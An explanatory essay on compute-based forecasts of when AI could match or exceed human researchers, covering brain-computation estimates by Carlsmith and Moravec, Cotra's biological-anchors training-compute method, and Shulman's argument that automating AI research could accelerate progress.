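# Compute-based forecasts of when AI could match or exceed human researchers

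## What a compute-based forecast claims and what it measures

Compute-based forecasting estimates when artificial intelligence will be able to do the work of human researchers. The forecaster works out how much computation such an AI would need and projects when companies will be able to supply it. Later versions of the method also account for AI speeding up its own progress as it becomes able to do research.

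Compute-based forecasts are older than today's AI industry. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain and predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010; in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. The inventor Ray Kurzweil settled on 2029 in 1999. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, has since 2001 given even odds of human-level AI by 2028. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, instead estimated the computation needed to train a brain-like system and got a median date of 2050. Her colleague Tom Davidson added the effect of AI on AI research and got 2040, though with newer data his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. This history comes from *AI Futures Model* (2025), by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. The group thinks the early predictions have held up surprisingly well compared with what the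 forecasters' contemporaries would have said. That may be right, but Moravec's first date passed without human-level AI, and Kurzweil's and Legg's dates have yet to arrive.

Carl Shulman gave his fullest public account of the question in June 2023, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, after working on it for about a decade. At the time he advised Open Philanthropy and was a research associate at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He publishes little on the subject under his own name, but Davidson's model grew out of his earlier work. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, said that many of his podcast guests traced their biggest ideas to Shulman.

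### The basic quantities

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip or a brain in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The totals are so large that forecasters write them as powers of ten and compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is three orders of magnitude larger than one of 10²³ FLOP.

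Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce a model, and inference compute is the number used to run the finished model. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second (FLOP/s). Together they perform 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10⁷ seconds, or a little under four months. If one copy of the finished model needs one chip, the company can use the same chips to run 10,000 copies the day training ends. Training compute therefore affects when a capable model first exists, and inference compute affects how much work its copies can do.

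Forecasters usually express growth as a doubling time. Something that doubles every six months doubles twice a year, and so quadruples. When several factors multiply, their doublings per year add up. In 2023 Shulman used rough figures from Epoch, a research group that collects data on AI. By those figures, spending on large training runs was doubling about every six months, the computation a dollar buys about every two years, and the efficiency of algorithms in less than a year, for which he used eight months. That makes 2 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 4 doublings a year, or 16-fold growth, slightly more than one order of magnitude.

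Better algorithms let a company reach the same performance with fewer operations. To put this progress on the same scale as chips and money, forecasters use effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithms since some base year. If a company trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and its methods need a quarter of the computation that base-year methods needed for the same result, its effective compute is 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

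Effective compute is a less exact unit than it appears. Shulman pointed out that some apparent software progress comes from having more hardware, because a company with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and because some methods help only in very large models. Measuring how much computation an algorithm saves also requires deciding what counts as the same performance. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) adds that it is getting harder to defend treating training compute as one number that determines ability. The AI Futures Project now displays its forecasts by default on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many test scores into one number per model. The group's forecasting model still uses effective compute, with each extra order of magnitude adding a fixed number of ECI points.

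### Shulman's argument in outline

Shulman starts with an input, the computation used for AI systems, which grew by more than 20 orders of magnitude between 1952 and the early 2020s. A little more than half of those orders of magnitude came in the 58 years to 2010, and the rest came in about a dozen years, roughly four times as fast. Growth sped up mainly because companies began to spend far more. For decades before that, researchers had spent similar sums and got more computation for them as chips improved.

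This growth cannot last. Shulman thought that companies could reach a 100-billion-dollar training run largely by turning existing chip factories over to AI, but that a trillion-dollar run would require building new ones. The supply of researchers who can move into AI from physics and other fields is also limited. If the scale-up ends without producing AI that can push research forward, progress will depend on ordinary growth in the economy and the population. Shulman therefore put a large share of his probability for such AI on the ten years after 2023, compared with the rest of the century. The growth was still continuing in 2026. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, published in World Commerce Review, cites Epoch AI in reporting that the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, more than tripling each year.

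The second part of the argument is about the supply of workers. In 2023 people designed the chips and invented the algorithms. Shulman counted tens of thousands of them at the chip designer Nvidia, more than 70,000 at the manufacturer TSMC, and somewhere between thousands and tens of thousands in AI research itself. It takes decades to raise and educate more people, but if software can do a researcher's job, adding a computer adds a researcher. In a 2024 interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he described a move from millions of scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs to the equivalent of billions and trillions. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026), by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, makes the more cautious claim that automation could add the equivalent of millions of people to the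 thousands who work on frontier AI today.

Once AI helps with the research, each improvement can come sooner than the last. Shulman supposed that human researchers alone improved software enough to double effective compute every eight months. If AI doubled what those researchers got done, the doubling time would fall to about four months. The improved AI would help more, so the next doublings might take two months and then one. These four doublings would take 15 months in total, compared with 32 at a steady eight months each. The doubling time keeps shrinking only if AI's contribution grows faster than the research gets harder. Shulman believed it would, because results had historically doubled faster than the number of people working on them.

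He expected software to lead because a better algorithm can go straight onto every chip a company already owns, while a better chip design helps only with chips made afterwards. The acceleration would continue until software reached the limits of the hardware. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* uses the term "intelligence explosion" for any case in which AI that builds better AI makes progress very fast.

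### When it arrives and how fast it goes

This outline combines two questions that need different evidence. Forecasters use "timeline" for the date at which AI reaches some level of research ability, and "takeoff" for the speed of progress after that. A model can cover one without the other. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The paper's model treats software engineering and research taste, the ability to pick the right experiments and learn from them, as a single skill. Much of the later acceleration may come from AI with better research taste than any human, so the paper presents the model as a forecast of the timeline only.

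A person can expect automation soon and a slow takeoff without contradiction. At the end of 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave even odds that AI would take over all coding at a leading company by mid-2032. He gave a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually everything, would follow within a year, and a 60 per cent chance that it would follow within three years. Some of the group's simulations go from automated coding to superintelligence in months, while in others progress stops accelerating and further gains have to wait for more chips.

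There is better evidence on whether AI research is moving towards automation than on whether automation would accelerate progress. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found empirical support for rapid progress towards automated AI research and treated the resulting acceleration as a separate question. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a CSET report, describes an expert workshop that ended without consensus on whether progress would accelerate or level off once AI research is automated. The report explains that the rival views rest on different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may fit both and leave the disagreement unresolved.

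The answers affect each other. AI that slightly speeds up research before the milestone makes it arrive sooner. In the AI Futures Project's model, early arrival tends to go with fast takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's builders, is not sure this is right, because if the milestone comes late, there will be far more chips by then and takeoff might be extremely fast.

### Choosing the milestone

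A forecaster has to define a milestone before estimating its date, and the definition can move that date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median year was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation, although the two milestones sound much the same. Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence in 2026, estimates that even for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median wait.

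Four milestones come up most often:

- AI that adds as much to research as the human staff does. Shulman's marker is a boost of 50 to 100 per cent to researchers' productivity. At the top of that range, 10,000 people get the results that 20,000 similar people would get without AI.
- The Automated Coder, from the AI Futures Project. This is AI for which a leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Humans may still choose the experiments.
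- Full automation of AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use the term Superhuman AI Researcher: roughly, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Cotra's test is that the leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and lose less than 25 per cent of its rate of progress.
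- AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the AI Futures Project calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI. In the group's model such a system could automate 95 per cent of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

Cotra places these milestones on one scale by asking how much output a field would lose if all the humans stopped work. Farming would still lose all of it, because tractors make farmers more productive but can't farm without them. A field reaches adequacy when machines alone can make at least some progress, parity when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the humans, and supremacy when the humans only hinder the work. The Automated Coder is close to parity for coding alone. Full automation in Cotra's sense lies somewhat beyond parity for AI research as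 a whole.

Shulman's marker can come well before parity, although he described it in similar words, as the point where AI's contribution becomes as large as the humans'. If AI doubles a laboratory's output, removing the AI would halve that output, but removing the people might still stop it entirely. In 2026, Cotra thought AI companies were probably in this position, with AI agents that clearly added to productivity but would likely get stuck within weeks on their own. She would not have been shocked to learn that adequacy had already been reached.

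Shulman argues for watching such an early point, when the system still has obvious weaknesses, because an AI that equaled humans in every respect would far outperform them in practice. He imagined it running on the tens of millions of advanced chips that factories make each year. It could work all 168 hours of the week, about four times a human schedule. It would have read vastly more than any person, and every copy could match the best specialist in the field. Shulman estimated that each chip could do the work of 40 or more of today's workers, so a research workforce of tens of thousands would become the equivalent of hundreds of millions. Weaker systems would have transformed the pace of research well before that, which is why he describes full human-level AI as "deep, deep into an intelligence explosion".

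Those weaker systems would make up for their lack of skill with quantity. A company can ask a model the same question many times and take the majority answer, or have it search through many possible moves, as DeepMind's Go programs did. It can also use models to write programming exercises, with tests to check the solutions, and train the next model on them. Models could write a billion such exercises, far more than a company would pay its staff to write.

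Patel doubted that this would be enough. If progress depends on the ideas of a handful of exceptional researchers, AI that helps with everything else may hardly matter. Shulman granted part of this. A self-driving car with ten times a human's accident rate saves the driver's wage but adds far more in insurance costs, so driving that is nearly good enough is worth almost nothing. Some research may be like that. But engineering takes up much of the working day even at leading laboratories, and a researcher who can hand it over has more time for the hard part. They disagree about how much the remaining human tasks limit the gains from automating the rest. The stronger that limit, the more of the gain comes only with full automation, and the less the early marker can show.

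By one estimate, AI has already passed that marker at Anthropic, a leading AI company. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI has sped up progress there to about 1.7 times its earlier pace, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### The steps of a forecast

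What comes out at the end is a spread of probabilities over dates, and usually a conditional one. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has stated outright that its dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. The group also admits that only some of the numbers in its model rest on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. With the milestone fixed, the work goes in roughly this order:

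1. Estimate how much computation the human brain performs, as a first guess at what human-level thinking requires.
2. Estimate the compute needed to train a system of that ability. Some forecasters now extrapolate test scores here and leave the brain out.
3. Spread probability over the orders of magnitude where the true figure could lie, using evolution and the brains of other primates as evidence.
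4. Project how fast spending, chips and algorithms will move through that range.
5. Convert the available inference compute into a number of AI researchers.
6. Calculate whether their work would make each doubling of software come sooner than the one before.
7. Add what AI could do for chip design and chip production.
8. Look for anything that more researchers cannot hurry, such as experiments, training runs or the supply of data.
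9. Compare the result with the speed-up that AI companies see today.
10. Combine the estimates, with their uncertainties, into a range of dates.

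## Estimating how much computation the human brain performs

The human brain already does the work that forecasters want AI to do, so its computation is a natural first guess at what such an AI would need. Forecasters try to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for any mental task people can do, such as solving a complicated software problem within an hour or reviewing a scientific paper within a week. The most detailed study is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who worked at Open Philanthropy. He consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, with less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

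Carlsmith uses the brain to estimate an amount of computation that should be enough to do what the brain does, though a well-designed AI could need less. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge in the area is steel. By studying the steel bridge, an engineer might become confident that 100,000 bricks would do the same job, but a better design might need far fewer. Carlsmith avoids asking how many FLOP/s the brain is "equivalent" to, since a steel bridge isn't equivalent to any particular number of bricks.

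### Counting synapses and spikes

Neurons communicate by short electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels down a fibre whose branches contact other neurons at points called synapses. When a spike reaches a synapse, it makes the receiving neuron a little more or less likely to spike, and stronger synapses have a larger effect. A computer model can represent this with one FLOP, by adding the synapse's strength to a running total for the receiving neuron.

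The simplest estimate multiplies three numbers. There are about 10¹⁵ synapses, each receives about one spike a second, and each spike costs about one FLOP, so the brain needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Any of the three could be wrong by a factor of ten or more:

| Assumptions | Calculation | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest estimate | 10¹⁵ × 1 × 1 | 10¹⁵ |
| A tenth as many synapses | 10¹⁴ × 1 × 1 | 10¹⁴ |
| A tenth as many synapses and a tenth as many spikes at each | 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 | 10¹³ |
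| 100 FLOP per spike | 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 | 10¹⁷ |
| 100 spikes a second | 10¹⁵ × 100 × 1 | 10¹⁷ |
| An update every millisecond, spike or no spike | 10¹⁵ × 1,000 × 1 | 10¹⁸ |

The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, for a total of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. The average firing rate is less certain. Several older estimates assumed around 100 spikes a second. Some neurons can fire faster than that, but Lennie (2003), whose work Carlsmith relies on here, calculated from the energy cost of spikes that neurons in the cortex average 0.16 a second. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings from live animals often show rates higher than Lennie's, but they may miss large numbers of neurons that seldom fire. Carlsmith uses an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second.

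One FLOP per spike may be too few. A spike's effect rises and fades over some milliseconds, and Sarpeshkar (2010) allowed at least 40 FLOP to model this. Carlsmith allowed up to 100, in case he had missed something. The lowest value for each input gives a total of 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the highest gives 10¹⁷. These totals also assume that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals, which gives the 10¹⁸ in the table.

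A model must also work out when each neuron fires. This may take roughly as much computation as modeling the synapses. Each neuron has thousands of synapses, but the model may have to check the neuron every millisecond, thousands of times more often than it spikes. A simple neuron model by Eugene Izhikevich needs 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. The classic Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the flow of ions through the cell's membrane, needs about 1,200 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in total. Carlsmith thought the Hodgkin–Huxley model was more detailed than the brain's tasks require, and his impression was that many computational neuroscientists would agree.

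Learning adds an uncertain amount of computation. The standard way of training artificial neural networks roughly doubles the computation needed for each pass through the network, and several of the experts expected something similar for the brain. Energy use supports a similar estimate, because more than half of the energy in the cortex goes to ordinary signalling, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else. Some changes, such as the growth of new synapses, are too slow and rare to require much computation. But neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns, so it may use a method that requires much more. Carlsmith also considered other signals, including hormone-like chemicals that spread between cells and the activity of non-neuronal cells. He expected them to add little computation because they are mostly slower, less precise or less common than spikes.

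### Dendrites and other disputed details

The biggest uncertainty about firing concerns dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its inputs. The simple models treat dendrites as wires, but they can combine inputs in more complicated ways and produce their own spikes. In one set of measurements in live animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as their cell bodies.

Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and later chief executive of Anthropic, argued that dendrites add little to the computation required. Because they branch like a tree, the number of places where inputs combine can't exceed the number of inputs. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs, adding them up takes 1,000 FLOP and turning the sum into an output takes perhaps 10 more, for a total of 1,010. If ten branches each process 100 inputs and the cell body then combines their results, the total rises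 only to 1,120. Even with a separate branch for every input, the total would be about 11 times the original.

The argument is strongest if the model already includes computation for every input at every time step. If the estimate counts only computation for spikes, but the dendrites need an update every millisecond, 100 or 1,000 extra branches per neuron could raise the total 100-fold or 1,000-fold. One expert Carlsmith consulted was sceptical of the argument as a whole.

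An experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) suggests a much higher figure. They trained an artificial neural network to predict when a detailed computer simulation of one cortical neuron would fire. An accurate network needed seven layers and, by Carlsmith's calculation, about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. At that rate, the whole brain would need about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. When they removed the effects of one type of receptor from the simulation, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough, so most of the difficulty came from that receptor.

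Carlsmith took the result seriously but gave it limited weight. Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network might be enough, and they were predicting the neuron's behaviour very precisely, perhaps more precisely than the brain's tasks require. Predicting a system can also take more computation than the system itself can perform. For example, forecasters use supercomputers to predict hurricanes, even though a hurricane couldn't be used as a supercomputer. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a direct test, teaching a living neuron a task that a seven-layer network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would make the case for the high figures much stronger.

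Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom faced the same choice of detail in 2008, when they estimated how much computation it would take to emulate a brain. They estimated 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons, 10¹⁸ for a network of individual spiking neurons, 10²⁵ for a model that includes the cells' chemistry, and 10⁴³ for one that includes the random behaviour of single molecules. Their dates also depend on the level of detail. In the table that Grace (2015) reproduces, a million dollars buys enough ordinary computing for the spiking network in 2042 at the earliest, and enough for a model of the electrical activity inside neurons, at 10²² FLOP/s, in 2068.

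In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, the consensus was that emulation would need between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s, well above Carlsmith's range. The attendees were not a random sample. They were also considering how to copy a brain, which may require details that don't affect how well the brain performs tasks.

Experts often disagree about whether the burden of proof lies with those who start from simple models that have had some success, and doubt that anything more is necessary, or with those who start from the complexity of the cell, and doubt that each simplification is safe. Neuroscience can't yet settle this. Researchers have had a map of the connections between the worm *C. elegans*'s only 302 neurons since 1986, but in 2020 still no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of conditions. Carlsmith doubted that a shortage of computing power was the main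 reason.

### Scaling up from parts of the brain

Another approach starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He describes it as detecting edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives about 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain.

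The scaling from retina to brain was uncertain from the start. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that he had earlier scaled by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain are usually much larger than those in the retina. Other reasonable measures, such as mass, synapses or energy use, give scaling factors from 1,000 to a million.

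The retina also does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and signaling when something expected fails to appear. Carlsmith's shorter account of his findings, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), compares Moravec's figure with neural networks that predict the retina's output. Those networks would need roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina. Scaled up to the brain, they give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, while Moravec's figure gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵, so estimates based on the same tissue can differ by up to eight orders of magnitude.

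Carlsmith tried the same approach with the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes:

1. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the network would need 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to keep up.
2. The network falls short of human vision, so multiply by 100 for the improvement needed. The result is 10¹² FLOP/s.
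3. Assume that this kind of recognition takes 1 per cent of the visual cortex, which holds 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons. The task then uses 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain.
4. Divide 10¹² by that share. The whole brain needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith calls the numbers in the second step and the 1 per cent in the third "very made-up". Other guesses give estimates from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. He treats this as weak evidence that the estimate based on counting synapses isn't far too low. The result is well above 10¹⁷ only if one assumes that the network does about a thousandth of the computation needed for human-level recognition and that the task uses only a hundredth of the first area of the visual cortex.

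### Limits from energy and communication

Physics sets a rough upper limit on the brain's computation. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. A computer running on the same power could perform at most that many FLOP/s if each operation erased one bit. If each erased eight bits, the limit would be about 10²¹ FLOP/s. With the multiplier circuits that chips use, it would be about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

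The brain's energy supply would strictly cap the FLOP/s needed to match it only if the brain worked like a chip. In theory, a machine can do very long calculations while erasing very few bits. Several experts were still confident that the true requirement is far below that cap, because cells are far from perfectly efficient. Laughlin and colleagues (1998) estimated that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the minimum energy. The energy argument is one reason Carlsmith thought a requirement above 10²¹ FLOP/s unlikely.

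The brain's computation can also be estimated from how much information it moves. Processors need data to reach them quickly, so a system's capacity for communication gives some indication of how much it can compute. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, treated each spike arriving at a synapse as one step through a network. Supercomputers perform 500 to 600 FLOP for each comparable step, and at that ratio the brain would need 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, compared the brain's communication with that of a single Nvidia V100 chip and thought the brain looked no better. He estimated that it might need 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith hadn't checked either estimate, and they differ by at least a factor of 100.

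### The range and the earlier estimates

Carlsmith gave most weight to estimates based on counts of synapses and spikes, and judged 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s a plausible range. His median was about 10¹⁵ for the type of brain model he studied most closely. He found the arguments for figures below the range stronger than those for figures above it. For instance, brains have to grow, get energy and fit inside a skull, and evolution can't redesign them from scratch. He also warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

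Older estimates mostly come out in the same region:

| Estimate | Basis | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, early 1970s | Switching operations in the brain | 10¹² |
| Moravec, 1988 | Retina, scaled by number of neurons | 10¹³ |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10¹⁴ connections, 200 calculations a second each | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Simulations of hearing and of the cerebellum, scaled up | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
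| Kurzweil, 2005 | Upper bound for simulating a particular person | 10¹⁹ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Emulation with individual spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Mainly synapses, spikes and models of neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |

The agreement between estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them multiply synapses by a firing rate and differ mainly in their inputs. If that method is wrong, all of those estimates are wrong. Estimates that include more biology can be much higher. Dettmers (2015), a blog post on deep learning and the brain, includes computation in the dendrites and arrives at about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Kurzweil used several figures. AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* takes 10¹⁶ from his book *The Singularity Is Near*, which also gives 10¹⁹ as an upper bound.

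Even a correct figure for the brain would not show how efficiently an AI would use its computation. According to a summary of Cotra's report on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten (2022), she assumed that an AI would need about ten times as much computation as the brain, or 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. She had compared human designs with natural ones, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In 2026, the blog's *Open Thread 422* relayed an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, however much machine-learning algorithms had changed in between. This objection is serious because the algorithms determine how much computation the AI needs.

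Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ changes the date of a forecast by only about four years, if the compute needed for training rises in proportion to the brain figure and effective compute grows at its recent rate. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that this rate has been about 10.7-fold a year, so an error of one order of magnitude shifts the date by about a year. At the 3.6-fold annual growth that Cotra expected, the full range would have covered about seven years.

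### One chip and one brain

In 2020 Carlsmith compared his estimates for the brain with Nvidia's V100 chip, which cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and with Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion and performed 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, reaches about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in AI. Later chips are a few times faster, which is a small difference on a scale of powers of ten.

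If the brain needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, one H100 chip has the raw speed of one brain. At the bottom of Carlsmith's range, one chip could match 100 brains, and at the top, matching one brain would take 100 chips. If the brain needs 10²¹ FLOP/s, it would take a million chips. This comparison matters later for estimating how many AI researchers a company could run.

An AI system also needs enough memory. Storing one byte for each of the brain's synapses would take 100 to 1,000 terabytes, which is the memory of about 1,250 to 12,500 H100s at 80 gigabytes each. Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the synapses in his brain simulation, so his program had to recreate the brain's wiring at every time step. An AI might need far fewer stored values than the brain has synapses, but then the brain's FLOP/s would also be a weaker guide to how much computation it needs.

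### Moravec's missed date

Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) shows how forecasting a date from a brain estimate can go wrong. He estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second and projected how computer prices would fall. He concluded, as quoted in the mailing-list post *Re: Hans Moravec* (Atkins, 1999), that supercomputers costing $10 million would be powerful enough for human-level AI by 2010, and that personal computers costing $1,000 would catch up by 2030.

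The hardware arrived early, in 2004, when Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Apple computers for about six million dollars and measured more than 10¹³ operations a second, as Moravec noted that year. But there was still no human-level AI by the end of 2010.

Later writers, including the AI Futures Project, treat Moravec's prediction as a failed forecast of AI itself. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue by the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, Moravec announces "strong AI" for about 2010. This reading is somewhat unfair to Moravec, because the sentence that Atkins quotes is only about computing power. The prediction still illustrates why the date when hardware matches the brain can't be used as the date when AI will arrive.

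One problem was that the supercomputers of the early 2000s weren't available for robotics. Moravec wrote that robots were working with about 10⁹ operations a second, which by his estimate matched the brainpower of a guppy. Software was the larger problem. Kurzweil allowed for a delay because he thought people could develop the software only once fast computers existed. According to Dettmers, Kurzweil expected computers to match the brain's power by 2020 and strong AI to follow by 2030.

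Yudkowsky objects to forecasting AI from estimates of the brain's computation. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. He argues that people can see that brains and chips use energy differently, but know much less about how either would use computation to think, so they don't notice that comparing computation may be just as uninformative. This is an objection to the assumption that AI will need about as much computation as the brain. It is weaker against Carlsmith, who claims only that a certain amount would be enough with the right software.

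Carlsmith made no claim about when anyone would have that software. He warned that AI as capable as the brain might not arrive soon even if his best guesses were right, because they cover only the compute needed to run such a system, not the compute needed to create it. For example, the image-recognition network ResNet-152 uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as much.

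## Estimating the compute needed to train a human-level system

Carlsmith did not estimate the compute needed for training. The best-known attempt is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra defined transformative AI (TAI) roughly as AI that would speed up economic growth tenfold, from about 3 per cent a year to 30 per cent. She pictured either a system that could take over a wide range of jobs or an automated scientist that could do the hardest parts of research, so her target is broader than automated AI research.

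Cotra estimated the training compute using six quantities from biology, which she called biological anchors. Three assume an ordinary neural network of about the brain's size and differ only in how long the network must wait for feedback. The others are the computation in a human lifetime, the information in the human genome and the computation in all of animal evolution. She weighted the anchors and combined them into one distribution. All the figures assume the methods of 2020, and she accounted for later improvements separately.

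### From the brain's speed to a training run

For the neural-network anchors, Cotra used this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the computation the model performs for each second of experience. H is the horizon length, the number of seconds of experience it needs before it can tell whether it did well. D is the number of such stretches of experience in its training. The anchor with the most weight has a medium horizon, and with central values the calculation goes like this:

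1. Start with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. With Cotra's tenfold allowance for less efficient design, F is 10¹⁶.
2. Estimate the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, much as learning adjusts the strength of synapses. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. People read about four words a second and react within about a quarter of a second, so 0.1 to 10 inputs a second should be enough. Cotra settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.
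3. Estimate the training data. From the needs of existing models, she put D at 1,700 × (parameters)^0.8. That gives about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples, or two per parameter.
4. Choose a horizon. The middle of her medium range is 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds.
5. Multiply: 10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ is about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP.

Cotra combined ranges of values instead of single best guesses. Her median for this anchor is somewhat lower, about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the training run would have cost thousands of times the world's annual output.

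In this formula, raising the estimate of the brain's computation tenfold raises training compute about 60-fold. The model performs ten times as many operations and has ten times as many parameters, which need about six times as much data. Carlsmith's range of four orders of magnitude for the brain therefore becomes about seven for training compute. At the recent growth rate of effective compute, that range shifts the date by about seven years, compared with four if training compute rose in proportion to the brain estimate.

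### How long the model must wait for feedback

*Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 summary of the report, gives the examples of a slot machine, which shows its result within a second, and starting a company, where it may take ten years to learn whether the idea was good. A model that predicts the next word of a text learns almost at once whether it was right, but a model that can learn only from the fate of a company needs ten years of simulated experience for each example.

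Horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, a range of about eight orders of magnitude. She expected short horizons to be enough for a lot of useful work, such as answering customers' calls or completing code, but not necessarily for transformative AI.

Cotra's argument for long horizons starts from how slowly neural networks learn. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, trained on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read, yet it was still much less useful than a person in almost every job that depends on language. An automated scientist would have to pick up new ideas as quickly as a human. Cotra doubted that researchers could write a learning method that good by hand, so training would have to produce a model that learns well. Evolution shaped this ability in animals over generations that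 each lasted months or years, and telling which of two models learns better might take about as much experience as one generation.

She tried the idea on a smaller problem, training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 × 10⁹ parameters and using 10¹¹ FLOP per second of experience. The formula gives 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020. That cost would explain why nobody had built such a model.

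Several methods can also shorten the horizon. Human supervisors can reward a step that is likely to pay off later. A long decision can often be split into short reasoning steps, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to longer ones. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota beat strong players after training with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about 20 minutes.

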